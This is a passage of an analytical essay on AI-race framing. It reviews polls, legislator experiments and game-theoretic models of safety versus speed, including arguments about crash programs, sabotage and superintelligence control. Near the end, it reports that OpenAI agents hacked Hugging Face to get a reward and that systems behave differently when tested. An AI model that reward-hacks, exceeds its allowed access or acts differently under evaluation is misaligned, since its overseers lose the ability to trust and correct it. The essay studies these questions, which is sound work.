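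Gallup found a shift of the same size on weapons in 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Of 3,128 adults, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked about a case where another country was building them, support rose to 53 percent. The Center for the Governance of AI had earlier cited a 2018 Brookings survey with the same pattern.

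Neither poll had a control group that answered the question twice without hearing about a rival. People who hear a warning and then the same question again can guess what answer the pollster is looking for, and some will give it. A simpler explanation for the weapons result is that whether to build a weapon nobody else has is a different question from whether to build one an enemy is building, and a sensible person can answer them differently without having been misled.

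Even so, the polls and the 2018 experiment are compatible, because mentioning a rival for the first time may move some people while arguing the point further may move hardly anyone. By 2025 few Americans were hearing about a rival for the first time, so a commission that announced a race was telling most of them what they already believed. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 85 percent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, in a survey that Gallup ran with the SCSP, the successor to the national AI commission. Their *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 87 percent thought AI attacks by foreign governments at least somewhat likely.

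### Experiments of 2026

The larger recent experiments do not vary race framing. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in the United States, China and five other countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participants chose between hypothetical policies whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choices. On average, people preferred rules that put safety before innovation, government authority over private authority, and international rules over national ones. They favored safety on average in every country, although in China the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). Political ideology did not predict support for regulation. The experiment measured preferences without any framing, so it is a useful baseline for a study that would add a rival to some of the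 choices.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to testing how wording affects answers. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that support for oversight held up across several framings of the question. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favors regulation and wrote the questions, so I would trust the consistency of the answers across its framings more than any single percentage.

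Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and elsewhere put people into a race instead of describing one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development was faster and earned more immediately, but each unsafe choice added to the player's own risk, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so or when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead.

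These patterns come from exploratory analyses that were not planned in advance, so the game should be repeated with new players. Risking a payment in a game is also very different from risking a disaster as a government. But if the pattern holds, hearing that one's country is losing would undermine caution more than hearing that it is in a race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that three times as many Americans thought China more advanced in AI as thought the United States was, although many were unsure. The Commission's own 2024 chapter described the United States as ahead in chips, computing power and models. Caution might be easier to defend if commissioners repeated that finding as often as they warned of a Chinese surge.

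### Safety against speed

Pollsters have often asked Americans to choose between careful and fast AI development, and the careful option has nearly always won by a wide margin. In the Gallup survey with the SCSP, 80 percent wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI even if that meant slower development, 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents.

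In the same survey, 79 percent said that it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, at least 59 percent of Americans must have held both views, so for most people, wanting to win does not mean wanting to drop the rules. The survey doesn't show whether they think rules help the country win or simply accept them as a drawback, because the question presented the rules as a drawback.

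Gallup also made the careful option easy to choose. "Maintaining" rules sounds moderate, data security is popular in its own right, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. Other pollsters worded their questions differently. The Axios Harris poll described in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) asked about companies and did not mention China. In December 2025, Fox News included staying ahead of countries like China in the fast option. In a 2024 poll given to TIME, the AI Policy Institute described the careful option as one that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries.

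| Poll | Careful option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules, even if slower | As quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Quick breakthroughs, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, 2025 | Careful development | Speed, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
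| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | "Careful controlled approach" | Be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% for the careful option in each party |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024, after the warning about China | Policies that limit development | Policies that allow the fastest development | 50% to 33% |

These polls differ too much to compare exactly, but adding China to the fast option does not seem to have helped it much. Fox News got nearly the same split as Axios Harris. The word "limits" seems to have hurt the careful side more than any mention of a rival did, probably because a limit sounds like a loss, whereas hardly anyone is against getting things right. A senator could use this table to defend almost any bill by choosing the row whose wording suits it.

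Who paid for the polls matters less here because sponsors with no stake in stricter rules, such as Fox News and the SCSP, got answers similar to those of groups that favor regulation. Those groups find large majorities for it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, reported support for slow and heavily regulated development. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers, commissioned the poll behind Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026).

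*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which Change Research made voters choose between stricter rules and the risk of giving up the lead to China. A majority chose stricter rules, though Republicans were less willing to do so than Democrats and independents. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland had 1,202 adults weigh arguments for and against proposals before Congress. Most found the argument that regulation might harm innovation convincing, but bipartisan majorities still backed all five proposals to regulate AI domestically.

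### How much winning matters

In the spring of 2025, the research organization RAND asked 2,000 adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent rated it at 6 or more out of 10, and concludes that the public appeared to want winning the race to be a top national priority. The question doesn't support that conclusion, because RAND didn't ask people to rank AI leadership against other goals, which they might have rated just as highly. Pew, which used labels instead of numbers, found in June 2026 that 43 percent considered American leadership extremely or very important.

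AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and asked how important several government goals for AI were. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

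In the same poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The 64 percent figure may fall when the news changes, because that month's news was unusually alarming, with AI agents loose on government websites and company leaders calling for restraint.

Republicans and Democrats differ more on the AI race than on human control of AI. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered American leadership in AI highly important, so race framing appeals more to Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties wanted AI under human control, and 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said AI was developing too fast.

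### A Manhattan Project without a poll

No pollster appears to have asked Americans whether they want a Manhattan Project for AI. RAND came closest in the same 2025 survey, a few months after the Commission's recommendation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that RAND asked, as AI systems become more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People could choose the U.S. government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. RAND paid for the survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

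"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who chose one of the arrangements, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. The Commission's program would probably count as a public-private partnership because it includes long federal contracts for private laboratories. The result could therefore give the program's supporters some encouragement, and supporters of an international body just as much.

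People who worried more about China were more likely to choose national options. Each additional point of concern, on a scale of 0 to 10, was associated with about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the U.S. government over "none of the above" and about 11 percent higher odds of choosing private firms. Concern was not clearly associated with choosing either partnership. Each additional point of belief in monitoring AI was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership. These associations come from a single point in time. People who already trust the U.S. government may also worry more about China, in which case a report that increased their worry would not increase their trust.

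A useful poll on the Commission's idea would have to describe it, including the cost, the companies that would get the money, their priority over other buyers, and the lack of safety conditions. Half of the sample could read a version that adds such conditions. A question that mentioned only a "Manhattan Project" would mostly measure what people think of the atomic bomb.

### Experiments on legislators

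The Commission writes for members of Congress and their staff, but nearly all of the evidence so far concerns voters. One exception is an experiment from late 2021, in which the political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to send each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six emails about AI, chosen at random (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails told a story, such as growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information, and a control email only introduced the think tank.

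The researchers then recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the control email, and expert information was just as effective. In both parties, emails about economic and geopolitical competition did no better than emails about ethical and social harm. If the same holds in Washington, a commission's message about AI would engage legislators as well with a story about an accident as with one about competition with China.

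Legislators who click on a message may not be persuaded to vote for the policy it supports, and stories can even reduce their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages could make state legislators less supportive of childcare policies, though the study did not test messages about AI.

The Commission's effect on its readers could be smaller or larger than these experiments suggest. Legislators and their staff know more than survey respondents and have firmer views, so one more report should move them less. But the Commission reports every year, both parties appoint its members, and its staff help draft bills. It also gives busy aides sentences they can put straight into speeches. An experiment that shows a respondent one paragraph and asks a question a minute later would not measure the effects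 of these differences.

### A study that would come closer

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, has shown that researchers can run experiments inside a legislature. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in an unnamed Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, picked at random. He could then see whether legislators took different positions on the bills he had briefed them on.

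Researchers could test how race framing affects legislators by using a bill that requires outside tests of advanced American models. One group of offices would get a briefing on the tests that doesn't mention China. A second would get the same briefing plus an accurate account of the competition with China that leaves open whether tests slow a country down or help it win. A third would get no briefing. The researchers would record who cosponsors the bill and how members vote, and a year later would ask staff to explain their member's position anonymously. The explanations would show whether people who hear about a race see safety as a constraint or an asset, which no existing study has measured.

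Congress has only 535 voting members, so if about half would back the bill anyway, a comparison of two equal groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points or more. With 7,300 state legislators, the same comparison could detect a difference of about three points. States also pass AI laws, although their legislators have less reason to care about China. Legislators also take cues from colleagues, which Zelizer studied alongside staff briefings in *Legislating while Learning* (2018). An office that hears the China version may pass it on to one that didn't, which would make the measured effect too small.

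The Commission could run a cheaper test itself. Its staff can't brief every office in the same week, so after the next annual report they could choose the order at random and compare the offices briefed in November with those still waiting in January. This would measure how a real Commission briefing affects the people the Commission writes for, but only over the two months before the remaining offices were briefed.

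## What models of a race say about safety

Experiments can measure whether talk of a rival makes people less careful, but they don't explain why it would. To study why, researchers build formal models in which they assume what each competitor wants, then work out how much care each will take when the others are making the same calculation.

### One formula, two uses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster, which ruins every team.

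A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival, so with enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.2 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety below 0.2, which gives it just under a 20 percent chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader has a 40 percent chance of success, but with enmity of 1 that success has no value to the runner-up. So the runner-up cuts its precautions. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

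| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Critics of race framing can use this formula to argue that a report calling two countries neck and neck, and stressing their hostility, lowers safety in two ways if the countries believe it. Supporters of a crash program can use it to argue that widening the lead raises safety. But a program may increase enmity as well as the lead. If it raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. If the rival responded with its own program, the lead might not grow.

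Enmity in this model also depends on fear of a disaster, because it is what a team loses when its rival wins, as a share of what it would lose in a disaster. If both countries became more afraid of a disaster, this share would fall even if they disliked each other as much as before. A report that described accidents vividly could therefore raise safety without saying anything favorable about China.

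Oddly, disaster can be more likely in the model when everyone knows every team's capability than when nobody knows any, including their own. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the risk is 50 percent when nobody knows and 67 percent when everyone does, because a team that knows it is close behind also knows that cutting corners is worthwhile. With five teams the figures are 80 and 83 percent.

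### Races that last longer than one move

The teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can settle into advancing only as fast as safety does. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, so the result depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

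If racing made two firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year and pacing halved that growth, both would be better off pacing once the risk from racing was equivalent to a yearly loss of more than about 5 percent. Each might still be tempted to race while the other paced.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China. Two governments that expect to watch each other for years are closer to this model than to one in which each side chooses once without seeing the other's choice, which is a reason to value inspections and visits.

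*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice that a government might face. In its model, two countries each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, or race toward it. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

Their formulas give thresholds for when countries race or pause. Suppose the countries are equal, the loser gets nothing and the faster side usually wins. If the harm to each country from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of victory, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does whatever the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

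A lead makes less difference than the earlier formula suggests. Suppose one country has an 88 percent chance of winning when both behave alike. If a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent, but the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent.

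Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Their political evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The thresholds follow from the formulas regardless of who wrote them, but the 15 percent is the team's own reading of expert surveys.

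### When precautions pay for themselves

All these models assume that precautions only slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the 2013 model, a reader objected that teams would have reason to be safe, at least in some respects, if they wanted their systems to work in the real world.

The formula can also cover cases where developers recover a share of their safety effort as better performance or more customers. The leader's safety is then its lead divided by the product of enmity and the share not recovered. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 if none of the effort is recovered, 0.4 if half is, and 1 if four-fifths is, at which point the risk disappears. If all of it is recovered, nobody gains from cutting corners and the lead stops mattering.

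Safety precautions therefore range from constraints to competitive assets. As in the NSCAI's case for testing, a precaution is more likely to give a developer a net advantage if it prevents failures that users would notice.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats performance and safety as things a developer invests in. One company builds a general model, others adapt it for particular uses, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety. A weak minimum that binds only the adapters can make the final product less safe, because the original developer can leave the safety work to them. A stronger minimum on both can make both better off, since each can then count on the other's effort.

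Safety research can also give a country a motive to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", which arises when competitors differ in how safe they expect their own systems to be. A country that has invested more in safety may then feel obliged to finish before a careless rival does. Kuiken's preference for AGI in American hands has a similar structure.

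### The argument that a crash program defeats itself

A month after the Commission proposed its AGI program, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quoted it as a sign that the idea of racing was gaining influence. Rather than dispute the racers' premises, they accepted them and drew a different conclusion:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. Otherwise coming second would be tolerable.
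2. States understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A rival that sees an American project nearing success therefore has reason to attack it or steal its results.
4. An advantage that large requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves the least time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers.
5. If the makers do keep control, a handful of them hold the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and democracy may not survive.
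6. Both states therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

Katzke and Futerman try to answer three possible objections to the third step. They argue that if the rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would do, it isn't racing, so the United States doesn't need to race either. Keeping the project secret would require hiding enormous data centers. And if the rival holds back because it expects to win, the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

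The sixth step is harder to defend. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cheating. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But if it values holding back alone at −50, it needs to be about 86 percent sure. The first premise, that coming second is a catastrophe, makes a race dangerous and also lowers the value of holding back alone. A state then needs more confidence in its rival before it holds back, so a great deal depends on inspection.

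Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because a superintelligence project would need huge, visible data centers and would be separate from the AI that hospitals and shops use. They concede that distributed training or more efficient methods could change this.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reached a similar conclusion from the hawkish side in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Schmidt had chaired the national AI commission that wanted to win the AI era. The three criticized the USCC's proposal by name, but described it as a desert compound seeking a "strategic monopoly". The commissioners had specified neither a site nor that aim.

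Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites could spot the compound and missiles could reach it. Burying it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars. China would feel equally threatened whether the project succeeded or the Americans lost control of it. It would also have cheap ways to interfere, escalating from spies and corrupted training data to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of such sabotage to hold both countries back, as nuclear weapons did, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

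They still want the United States to compete, with AI-enabled weapons, domestic chip factories and location checks on chips. Someone can therefore accept nearly all of the Commission's recommendations on chips but reject its crash program.

A state may not carry out a threat to attack a rival's AI program. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless data centers, and think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They don't rule out war, since the United States risked one over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If they are right to doubt the threat, a country that starts a crash program is less likely to provoke a war, but its rival's remaining option is to race as well.

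The threat might also apply to companies. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Chinese military researchers linked AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, to US capabilities more broadly. If Beijing sees a company's success as a national one, the United States would not reassure it just by avoiding a government program.

### The argument for a secure lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner starts from the same premise of decisive advantage. He compares the advantage from a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had better technology and destroyed a large Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He expects China to compete seriously by building power plants faster and stealing American algorithms.

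His argument for winning is partly about safety. He expects building superintelligence to be so dangerous that the leader might need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or use much of its compute on control. A country two years ahead could do that and still be ahead. With a lead of two months, it would have "no margin at all for safety". He wants the leader to "cash in" part of its lead when necessary, as the leader in the 2013 model does.

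He thinks a treaty would be unstable because a country that cheated and got a few months ahead on superintelligence might gain everything, which is also why the race is urgent. Cutting nuclear arsenals from tens of thousands of warheads to thousands was fairly safe because a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning, with a promise not to interfere in China's affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits.

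Katzke and Futerman reply that a lead large enough to buy time is also large enough to provoke an attack. Aschenbrenner expects a rival to consider attacking, and his deal is meant to prevent it. But China would have to trust a promise from a country that would soon be able to break it without consequences. He does not explain why that promise would be easier to believe than a treaty between equals.

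Others questioned Aschenbrenner's premises. Kannegieter (2024) wrote in Lawfare that his claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* called his account "performative", meaning that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world he describes. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later checked the forecasts and found those on computing and energy more convincing than those on politics. For instance, Washington loosened chip controls, whereas Aschenbrenner's account implied it would tighten them.

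### How long a lead or a pause would last

The economist Li Gan models both plans in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan assumes a follower six months behind that initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. That learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six. Aschenbrenner's lead would therefore give the leader more time than its length suggests.

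Some of Gan's results also support those who see safety as a constraint. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap on the leader's risk makes the leader safer but the world less safe, because it slows the leader late in the race, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Reducing what the follower learns from the leader lengthens the lead. That supports protecting laboratories from spies, which doesn't require the leader to go faster.

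Gan also models a pause that both countries accept and monitor. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can advance. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating is thus sound, but better monitoring can also give the countries more time.

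*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three American companies. They go from AI that automates programming to AI that beats the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule on how much compute goes into making models more capable would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the probability to about 4 percent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, would lower the probability only to 54 percent. Gan expects the September accord at the White House to leave the race as fast as before because it provides for audits but no speed limit.

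This matters for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on someone using a secure national lead to pause. A company two years ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of a rival in San Francisco has little reason to stop for six months unless the government makes the rival stop too.

Gan's figures depend on his assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of the companies' rivalry so that the model would reproduce the racing speed he had assumed. His comparisons between policies are more useful than the absolute figures, though they also depend on those inputs.

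### What 2026 has tested

Chinese models have caught up quickly on benchmarks, which casts doubt on a plan that needs a two-year lead. But nobody outside the American laboratories knows how much their unreleased models add to the lead.

The models also assume that a team can choose its safety level and know what that level is. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 investigations of OpenAI agents that hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. They add that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently. A leading team that paused for six months might therefore struggle to tell whether the pause had improved safety.

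This autumn's pauses by Anthropic and OpenAI fit Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that rivals restrain themselves when the shared danger looks large. The prediction also fits an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI. But the pauses lasted weeks, and the companies had other reasons to look careful.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, raising the maximum chance of losing everything from 10 to 90 percent made players somewhat more careful, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance. Players responded more to their opponent's last move. If officials behave the same way, warnings about catastrophe will affect their choices less than the models predict, and visible restraint by a rival will affect them more. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026),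 language models played the same game and adopted more extreme strategies than the human players did, so they would be poor substitutes for people in such tests.

The central premise of arguments about a crash program is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. That premise is untested, as is the claim that a rival would sabotage a project to stop it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have attacked the other's data centers for that purpose, but successful covert sabotage would look like a training run that went badly. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American crash program could lead China to start racing.

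Nobody has measured how much the effort spent on safety improves performance or attracts customers, which determines whether safety is a constraint or an asset. Anthropic and OpenAI could now estimate part of this, because they know what they lost through their delays and could check whether customers who care about safety made up for any of it.
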